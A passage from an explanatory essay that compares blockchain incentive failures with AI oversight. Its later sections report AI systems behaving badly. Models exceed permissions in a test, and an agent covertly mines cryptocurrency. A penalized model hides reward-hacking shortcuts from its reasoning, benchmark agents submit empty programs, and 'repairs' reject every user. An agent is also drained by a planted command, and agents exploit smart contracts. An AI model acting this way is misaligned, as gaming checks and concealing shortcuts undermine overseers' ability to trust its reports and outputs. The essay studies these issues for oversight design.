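Some builders have tried to fix this themselves. Beaverbuild, Flashbots and the software company Nethermind set up BuilderNet, whose members share their streams of transactions inside secure hardware meant to stop them from stealing each other's trades. BuilderNet absorbed Beaverbuild's share during 2025 and produced 25.5 percent of blocks by January 2026. Zhang and colleagues criticize it because the members no longer bid against each other and newcomers need special hardware. *Boost+* (2026) adds that BuilderNet has no formal mechanism for aligning its members' incentives. Secure hardware has spread anyway, and builders were using it for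 nearly half of Ethereum's blocks by August 2026, according to Allen and colleagues.

#### An attack on the repair

The split also created a new target for attack, because a relay has to keep each block's contents secret until the proposer commits to the block. In April 2023, a proposer exploited a flaw in a relay's software to see a block's contents early and rearrange them. The operators of the trading bots whose transactions were in the block lost about $25 million.

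Slashing could not have prevented this, because the gain was hundreds of times larger than the deposit Ethereum required for each validator, which was 32 ether, worth less than $60,000 at the time. Relay operators fixed the software, and in May 2024 American prosecutors charged two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, with wire fraud and conspiracy. The jury in New York could not agree on a verdict, and the judge declared a mistrial in November 2025. As with Eisenberg's trades on Mango Markets, it was hard to say whether exploiting a program meant deceiving anyone.

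#### The next version

Ethereum's developers now plan to build the split into the network's own rules, so that proposers and builders no longer have to trust a relay. The change is part of an upgrade called Glamsterdam, which developers expected to launch in the second half of 2026, according to The Defiant's *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Enters Final Devnet Phase With 200M Gas-Limit Target*. The official schedule in *EIP-7773* (Beiko, Stokes and colleagues, 2024) lists a first public test on 6 October. A second is set for 15 December, but the main network still had no date in late November, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

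Glamsterdam should make an attack like the one in 2023 harder. But it keeps the auction, so if Zhang and colleagues are right about the cause, a few builders will continue to dominate. A later upgrade, Hegotá, addresses one danger of that dominance, which is that a few builders could agree to leave out someone's transactions. Its main feature, FOCIL, had been chosen by the time of the Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint 9* (2026). Groups of validators will list transactions that a block must include, and the network will reject a block that leaves them out without good reason. A builder will still decide the order of transactions, so Ana may still pay $1,030.

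Five years of repairs have made MEV more orderly. Auctions have replaced public bidding wars, and small validators get a share of the proceeds. But each repair has had side effects that required another repair, and none has removed the profit that caused the original problem.

### Kinds of repair

Other repairs to blockchain incentives have had similarly mixed results. The table gives one example of each main type.

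| Type of repair | Example | What improved | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the payoffs | Ethereum separated building from proposing | Small validators can share in MEV | A few builders make most blocks |
| Add a delay | Bittensor hid validators' scores for a time | Copying other validators became less profitable | Some validators still had reason to copy |
| Restrict entry | UMA limited who may propose answers | Wrong proposals fell by 59 percent | Voters with bets can still decide disputes |
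| Use emergency powers | Ethereum reversed The DAO theft | Investors got their ether back | The currency split in two |
| Replace an incentive with a proof | Some rollups prove each result | Nobody needs a reward for finding false results | The program may still have bad rules |

Changing the payoffs is the only one of these repairs that relies purely on incentives, and its side effects are the hardest to predict because participants will still look for the most profitable response to the new rules. A delay is simpler, but as The DAO showed, it mostly helps when somebody uses the time. Restricting entry gives up some of the openness that made a blockchain attractive. Optimism did this when it went back to a single trusted proposer, and it has since reopened its system.

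Emergency powers have the best record of returning money. *State of Optimistic Proof* (Heechang, 2024) describes how the rollup Blast halted its network and removed a transaction linked to a theft, which helped recover $62.5 million. Blast could do this because one organisation ran the network, and that organisation could have removed an honest user's transaction just as easily.

Arbitrum tries to limit this danger by combining emergency powers with delay. A dispute in its challenge game can last up to two periods of about 6.4 days, and its Security Council then has two days in which it may step in. The council can therefore correct the result without having to decide every case.

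Large interventions don't scale well. Ethereum's users spent a month arguing about one theft, and the blockchain industry had 135 recorded incidents in the first half of 2026. A permanent power to rescue a system can also make people careless, as when Optimism launched its dispute system without an outside audit. For AI oversight, this suggests judging an emergency power partly by how often people need it, because frequent use means the incentives aren't working as intended.

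### Replacing an incentive with a proof

Validity proofs avoid the verifier's dilemma because nobody has to look for false results. The operator of a rollup processes the transactions and attaches a short cryptographic proof that the new balances follow from them. A smart contract on Ethereum can check the proof with far less computation than repeating the work would take, and it rejects any result whose proof fails. Users don't have to wait a week in case someone challenges a result, and an honest checker doesn't need millions of dollars for a deposit.

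In June 2024, rollups that used challenge games still held about 75 percent of the money in all rollups, according to Heechang, although many people had expected validity proofs to replace the games quickly. Validity proofs were expensive to produce and hard to keep up to date as Ethereum changed. Some networks combined the two. Taiko accepted results unless someone objected and required a proof only then, which it expected to happen for about 1 percent of blocks. It also supported several proof systems in case one had a bug. Base has since moved in the same direction.

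A validity proof shows only that a program ran correctly. Allen and colleagues treat whether the program reflects what its users wanted as a separate question. The winning bids of zero in MakerDAO's auctions would have passed such a check, since the auction contract accepted them. Ben's two trades, and Ana's purchase between them, would also have passed.

#### Proofs about every possible run

Formal verification goes further, because it can prove that a program has a given property no matter what anyone does with it. Until recently, it took too much work for most software. The proof of seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. AI is now greatly reducing that work. The agents that Burgelin and colleagues tested, for example, designed and verified a new protocol in about a day.

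If this kind of work becomes routine, it could remove many of the code flaws behind blockchain thefts. Trying to prove that no investor could withdraw more than their share would have exposed the mistake in The DAO. But someone would have had to write that requirement down first, and The DAO's developers had no specification.

A few incentive problems can also be stated as claims for a computer to prove. For example, a designer might ask for a proof that no borrower can profit within one lending contract by making their own loan fail. Such a proof would be useful for a lender like Euler, but it wouldn't cover money the borrower could make elsewhere, just as a flawless proof about a network's program wouldn't cover a validator's bet against the network's token.

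Formal proofs work best for properties such as memory safety, which don't depend on what anybody wants. An AI developer could use them to show that an oversight system always deducts a penalty when a judge finds misconduct. They wouldn't show whether the penalty is large enough or whether the model cares about it.

### Are losses falling?

If repairs were working across the industry, losses from incentive flaws should be falling, but the available figures don't settle whether they are. Three of the largest cases in the record happened within eleven months. Beanstalk lost about $77 million (not counting its own tokens) in April 2022, Mango Markets lost about $110 million that October, and Euler lost $197 million in March 2023. The three losses total about $384 million before any refunds.

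Incentive flaws must have cost less than $340 million in the first half of 2026, and probably much less. Gattermayer and colleagues counted losses of about $940 million in that period, but $577 million came from the thefts at Kelp DAO and Drift Protocol, which began with security breaches, not flawed incentives. Another $26 million came from Truebit's arithmetic error. The remainder also includes other coding errors and stolen keys. Because the $340 million figure is only an upper limit and covers only six months, it doesn't establish that incentive flaws cost less than in 2022.

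Counts of losses from price manipulation are also hard to use. Kota cites one that puts losses in 2022 above $400 million, while Wu and colleagues found only $524 million for the whole period from October 2020 to March 2026. The two counts probably define the attacks differently. If they covered the same attacks, more than three-quarters of the losses would have come in 2022, and losses would have fallen sharply since then.

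Any trend in losses would also have to account for the amount of money at risk. Suppose losses fell from $400 million to $200 million a year while the money in these systems fell from $100 billion to $40 billion. The loss per dollar would have risen from 0.4 to 0.5 cents. Theft figures also leave out almost all MEV, because nobody reports losses like Ana's $20 as theft.

#### What convergence would look like

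Repairs converge if each one leaves less harm behind than the last. Suppose a flaw costs $100 million, and every repair leaves another flaw that costs a fraction *r* as much. The total cost, however long this goes on, is

$100 million / (1 − *r*).

If the first flaw costs $100 million and each repair is followed by a new flaw that costs half as much as the one before, the total never passes $200 million. If each new flaw costs 90 percent as much, the total approaches $1 billion. If each costs as much as the last, the total grows without limit, and the designers are only replacing one problem with another.

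Nobody can yet quantify *r* for MEV, because the harm keeps changing form. A congested network, a $25 million attack on a relay and a market with two dominant builders can't be measured in a common unit. Researchers could start with a simpler quantity, such as how much ordinary traders lose to people like Ben per $1,000 traded, and measure it the same way before and after Glamsterdam and Hegotá.

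For thefts, the best evidence would be a yearly count of incentive flaws that keeps the same definition each year and reports losses as a share of the money at risk. It should separate old kinds of attack on careless new projects from new kinds of attack on projects that had already made repairs. Designers already know how to prevent the old kinds, so many of those would mean that they don't always use what they know. If new kinds kept appearing, that would mean designers are still working out how to prevent them. The count should also record how often people had to halt a network or reverse a transaction, since losses can stay low for years mainly because of these emergency interventions.

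## How far does the record carry over to AI systems?

Ethereum's developers have spent years changing the rules that traders face, but they can't change the traders, whereas an AI developer can change both the rules and the AI system. Sceptics of the comparison rely heavily on this difference, and it makes some blockchain failures less likely to recur with AI. But AI systems also lack some protections that blockchains have had.

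### Choosing, stopping and retraining the participants

Anyone can open a blockchain account without registering, so an offender can come back under a new name. But a developer who has two models check each other knows which models they are, so weaknesses that depend on false identities, such as splitting tokens among 100 accounts to gain votes, should matter much less inside one company's systems.

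But a stranger can still act through a known agent. Marino describes AIxbt, an agent that held its own ether and sent about $100,000 of it to an attacker who had inserted a command into its instructions. Checking who built the agent would not have prevented this.

Blockchain developers have no equivalent to retraining a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards OpenAI adds to its products, went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. If half of Ethereum's validators broke a rule, its developers could raise the penalty, but they couldn't replace the validators with better-behaved ones.

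OpenAI built both the model and the test, so the result is weaker evidence about situations the test left out. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is encouraging, but a model that is honest when little is at stake may still cheat when it has much to gain.

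Retraining also can't undo what an agent has already done. Marino mentions Lobstar Wilde, an agent that accidentally sent tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip. A bank can often reverse a mistaken payment, but a blockchain normally can't. Exchanges can still identify customers, and the issuers of some dollar-backed tokens can freeze those tokens, but an agent could avoid these controls by using less strict services. A developer's advantage is therefore largest before an agent has money or access to the outside world.

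### Rules that participants can't read

Anyone can study a smart contract before attacking it, but an AI developer can keep the scoring rules private, which should make loopholes harder to find. Secrecy may not help much during training, when a model makes many attempts and learns from its scores. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a loophole on each attempt, it has a more than 99 percent chance of finding it within 5,000 attempts. Training then makes the model more likely to use the loophole again.

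Secrecy also keeps out people who would have reported a flaw. Outsiders found the problem with the proposed freeze of The DAO's money because they could read the code. A developer who hides the rules has to pay for that kind of review or do without it.

A model may also guess at rules that nobody has told it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has published extracts from a model's reasoning in hypothetical scenarios. In one, the instructions prohibited writing code. The model's reasoning included the possibility that somebody was monitoring it, followed by the statement that "there is no penalty for using code". A trader deciding whether to break a rule might reason similarly. But this single extract was chosen as an illustration and can't show how often such reasoning affects what models do.

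### Do AI systems want the reward?

Most people who attack blockchains are motivated by money and would presumably rather keep a deposit than lose it. An AI model's aims come from training, and they may not match the reward its developer had in mind. Training might produce a model that stays honest even when it could gain by cheating, which would make large deposits unnecessary. It might also produce a model that doesn't mind losing a deposit and so wouldn't be deterred by the threat of losing one.

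Some models may pursue money anyway, because it helps with so many other goals. Marino cites researchers at Alibaba who found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to. A penalty might deter an agent like that, provided it interfered with whatever goal the money served. One incident can't show how common such behaviour is.

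#### A penalty on the wrong thing

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) gives better evidence about how models respond to penalties. It describes a small training run, not part of any model Google released, with a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a good score without properly doing the task. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer.

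During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 26 percent more, or 1,260, at the end. The number it didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459, while the number it mentioned would have fallen from 888 to about 801. Someone who judged the run only by what the model said would have thought shortcuts had fallen by about 10 percent.

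In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty, rather than training in general, caused the change.

The result resembles what happens when an overseer fines a visible proxy for the real offence. Arbitrum's limit on candidates voting for themselves had a similar weakness, because candidates could buy votes through a new account. In both cases, the easiest way to avoid the penalty was to change what the overseer could see.

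The likeness has limits. A candidate who uses a second account knows about the rule and means to get around it. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model so that penalized text becomes less likely, which can make the model stop mentioning shortcuts without any intention to hide them. Removing the fine may be enough to make a person stop hiding something, but a model's trained habit of silence might remain until more training removes it.

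Google also had a second run to compare with the first, which is rarely possible on a live blockchain. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the episode to explain why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Avoiding such penalties keeps the reasoning useful as a warning but doesn't guarantee that it is complete. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at controlling what its reasoning showed than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the test that measures this ability didn't exist yet.

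### Copies working at machine speed

Blockchain participants are often rivals, and rivalry has stopped some attacks. When a buyer at MetaDAO pushed up a price to win a vote, other traders made money by selling to the buyer. Copies of one AI model may all make the same mistake, or collude without communicating, so a developer can't assume that one will correct another. But copies are well suited to experiments, because a developer can give the same model the same temptation 1,000 times and change one detail, such as the size of the penalty.

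Blockchain attacks already happen at machine speed, so speed is a smaller difference than it first appears. Euler lost $197 million in four minutes. But until recently, people worked out most of the attack strategies, which could take weeks. AI agents can speed up that stage too. A waiting period like The DAO's 27 days would then give an attacker's agents time to search for another flaw while people were still arguing about the first.

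### AI agents that search for flaws

Smart contracts are convenient for measuring how well AI agents find flaws. Researchers can copy a blockchain's state from just before a past attack and let an agent attack the copy without risking real money.

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested whether AI agents could exploit smart contracts, using SCONE-bench, a set of 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent had an hour to find a flaw in each contract and profit from it. Ten models between them succeeded on 207 of the contracts. To check whether the models were just reproducing attacks from their training data, the researchers looked separately at the 34 contracts attacked after that data ended. Three models succeeded on 19 of these, or 56 percent, up from 2 percent for the best models a year earlier.

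In February 2026, OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec released EVMbench, a benchmark that uses 120 flaws human auditors had found in 40 projects. The best agent detected 45.6 percent of the flaws and exploited 72.2 percent of a selected subset. EVMbench concludes from these results that finding flaws was the main obstacle.

*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) challenged that conclusion in March. About 36 of the 40 projects dated from before August 2025, so some models might have trained on the auditors' reports. Peng and colleagues collected 22 real attacks from after mid-February 2026, too late for any of the models to have trained on them. The best agent detected 65 percent of the flaws, but no agent carried out a profitable attack in 110 attempts.

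*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) is the largest of these tests. It covers 541 attacks on nine blockchains and also tests agents on repairing flaws.

| Test | Material | Flaws found | Success in exploiting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, December 2025 | 405 contracts attacked in 2020–2025 | Not scored separately | 51% (ten models combined) |
| EVMbench, February 2026 | 120 flaws from audits | 45.6% | 72.2% of a selected subset |
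| Peng and colleagues, March 2026 | 22 attacks after mid-February 2026 | 65% | None |
| CyberChainBench, June 2026 | 541 attacks in 2020–2026 | 37.5% | 43.7% of the original attacker's profit, on average |

The scores for exploiting flaws vary so much partly because the tasks differ. CyberChainBench gives agents the faulty function and the type of flaw to attack. Peng and colleagues gave no hints, and their agents had to gather information from the copied blockchain themselves. In EVMbench, one agent's score rose from 65.2 to 95.7 percent when people gave it hints. Peng's team also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that agents can't replace human auditors, because one member works at BlockSec, a firm that sells security services.

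Memory probably also explains part of the scores. On CyberChainBench, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.3 percent of the flaws exploited in attacks before 2025, but only 20.9 percent of those exploited later. Its attack score fell much less, from 44.9 to 38.8 percent. All these tests used models that companies have since replaced with stronger ones, so current agents would probably do better.

#### Code flaws and incentive flaws

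These tests mostly measure the ability to find code flaws. CyberChainBench classifies 18 percent of its cases as missing access controls, 17 percent as unchecked inputs and 9 percent as re-entry errors, and finding these flaws doesn't require thinking about incentives. Another 23 percent involve manipulated prices, which are closer to the incentive flaws that matter for AI oversight. The largest group, at 32 percent, is accounting errors. It includes rules that the program follows correctly but that let someone take more than they should, so it may contain some flaws like Euler's.

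The agents' most common mistake was to label accounting errors as price manipulation. They could often tell that a program was losing money, but not whether it had miscounted or had relied on a price that somebody could manipulate. A designer needs to know which, because the two problems require different fixes.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge a more serious gap. Their tests leave out attacks on voting and attacks that unfold over time, because nearly every case takes place within a single transaction. The tests therefore can't show whether agents would foresee bribed jurors, absent bidders or checkers who stop checking. Programs such as SquirRL, which search a simulation for profitable strategies, come closer to covering those problems.

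The most useful evidence about incentives in CyberChainBench came from unintended flaws in its scoring. An early version gave agents 30 percent of the marks for any attack program that compiled, meaning that it could be translated into a form a computer can run. Agents collected these marks by submitting empty programs. In the repair task, some agents blocked an attack by making the contract reject everyone, so Huang and colleagues began requiring that ordinary transactions still work. The researchers had to close loopholes in their scoring much as blockchain designers do, although the agents had no money to gain.

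### Does cheaper search favour attackers or defenders?

Xiao and colleagues also tried their agents on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Two models each found two profitable flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running one of the models, GPT-5, on all the contracts cost $3,476, so an attacker would have made $218.

Defense looks much cheaper. The attacker had to search about 1,400 sound contracts for each faulty one, and each success cost $1,738 on average. A developer checking one contract before launch would have paid about $1.22 for the same search. If both sides have the same agent and the developer uses it first, the attacker should find little that the developer missed.

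That advantage shrinks after launch. A contract that passes a search this year may fail next year, when agents are better, and its developer may be unable to change it. Only 153 of the 541 cases in CyberChainBench had an upgradable design. Even then, agents found repair harder than attack. The top-scoring agent overall produced working repairs in only 23.4 percent of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked the attack in 98.9 percent of cases, but its repairs left ordinary transactions working in only 1.1 percent.

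Defenders also have to be more thorough than attackers. Suppose a contract has five independent flaws and a search has a 50 percent chance of finding each. An attacker who needs to find only one has a 97 percent chance of success, while a developer who needs to find all five has a 3 percent chance. Repeated searches help the developer, unless the agent keeps missing the same flaw.

Xiao and colleagues saw the race happen when a real attacker independently used one of the two flaws to take about $1,000, four days after their agent had found it. The researchers had found no way to contact the contract's anonymous developer. In the other case, an unknown volunteer rescued the money and returned it to its owners.

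Making flaws easier to find therefore favours defenders when they can search first and still change the design. AI developers can usually do both with an oversight scheme, by testing it before use and rewriting it later. They also face the problem that made Gemini's repairs fail. A rule that rejects all of an agent's work is safe but useless, so tests of a repair have to check that honest work still passes.

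### Failures get recorded, and successes don't

Nearly all of this evidence starts from successful attacks. The 541 cases in CyberChainBench come from a public collection of past attacks, so every contract in those cases was faulty. Someone who read only such collections might conclude that smart contracts almost always fail.

The search of new contracts, by contrast, found only two profitable flaws among 2,849 contracts, or about one in 1,400. That is a lower limit, because the agents surely missed some flaws, and the contracts were mostly small tokens that may be simpler than a lender or an exchange. Still, judging the designs requires counting the contracts nobody writes about. The 276 attacks on prices and similar quantities would mean the designs were terrible if they came from 500 projects, but mostly sound if they came from 50,000.

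Deterrence makes the bias worse, because a validator who is deterred from cheating by the penalty leaves no trace. Some failures also leave no trace, such as when a checker stops checking or a juror votes for the expected answer, so a complete record wouldn't necessarily make the incentive designs look better.

The evidence should also include long-running systems. Allen and colleagues report that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, while other blockchains have had several. Nobody has taken Bitcoin over by out-mining everyone else, although the possible gain from doing so has grown enormously. Supporters of incentives can fairly count that as a success.

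Bitcoin's survival is limited evidence that incentives can keep a system secure. If the risk of a takeover were the same every year, 17 years without one would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only an annual risk above about 16 percent. People also choose Bitcoin as the example because it survived, and ignore thousands of abandoned currencies. As Budish and Buterin suggested, it may owe its survival partly to specialised machines or honest miners, not only to its rewards.

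Published tests could make AI oversight look more successful than it is, the opposite of the bias that lists of thefts create for blockchains. A theft on a blockchain is public within minutes, but a company can keep quiet about a model that cheated in training. Google chose to publish its result, but this bias could remain until companies have to report such cases.

### How to measure transfer

Researchers could test the comparison directly by having AI agents play games in which the best strategy for a self-interested person is known, such as the earlier game with two validators. In the version with stakes, a validator profits from breaking the rules only if the chance of getting caught is below 40 percent. Researchers could tell some agents that the chance is 20 percent and others that it is 60 percent, then compare what they do.

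| What the agent does | 20% chance of getting caught | 60% chance of getting caught | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the penalty | Breaks the rules | Follows the rules | It weighs rewards as a trader would |
| Never cheats | Follows the rules | Follows the rules | Training keeps it honest, and the stake adds nothing |
| Always cheats | Breaks the rules | Breaks the rules | It has another goal, or doesn't mind losing the stake |

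Only the first pattern would support using blockchain deposits as a guide. The second would be encouraging about the model but would not show that deposits work, and it might change under a larger temptation. Researchers should therefore repeat the game with higher rewards and with goals that come from outside the game.

Researchers could test AI agents on games that people have already played for money. In the peer prediction experiment by Gao and colleagues, players learned to coordinate on reports that revealed nothing. If AI agents did the same under the same payments, the human result would be a useful warning about AI. If they kept reporting honestly, designers could worry less about this failure. The games would need unfamiliar names and stories, because a model that recognised a famous experiment might repeat what was in its training data.

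ARIA's planned Arena could host tests like these. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes it as a live, hostile environment for measuring how agents coordinate and fail. When that notice appeared, ARIA was looking for a partner to build the Arena and hoped to open it in the third quarter of 2026. A call for proposals, *ARIA Scaling Trust*, offered to fund teams before the launch. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether the Arena has opened.

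A smaller ARIA project came closer to the question. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes research on whether AI agents that don't trust each other can design, negotiate and follow their own contracts. To measure how far the blockchain record carries over to AI systems, such a test would have to include contracts that an agent could profit from breaking, and vary the penalty. The Arena could do this on a larger scale by giving people and AI agents the same contracts, with prizes large enough that both would try hard to get around them.
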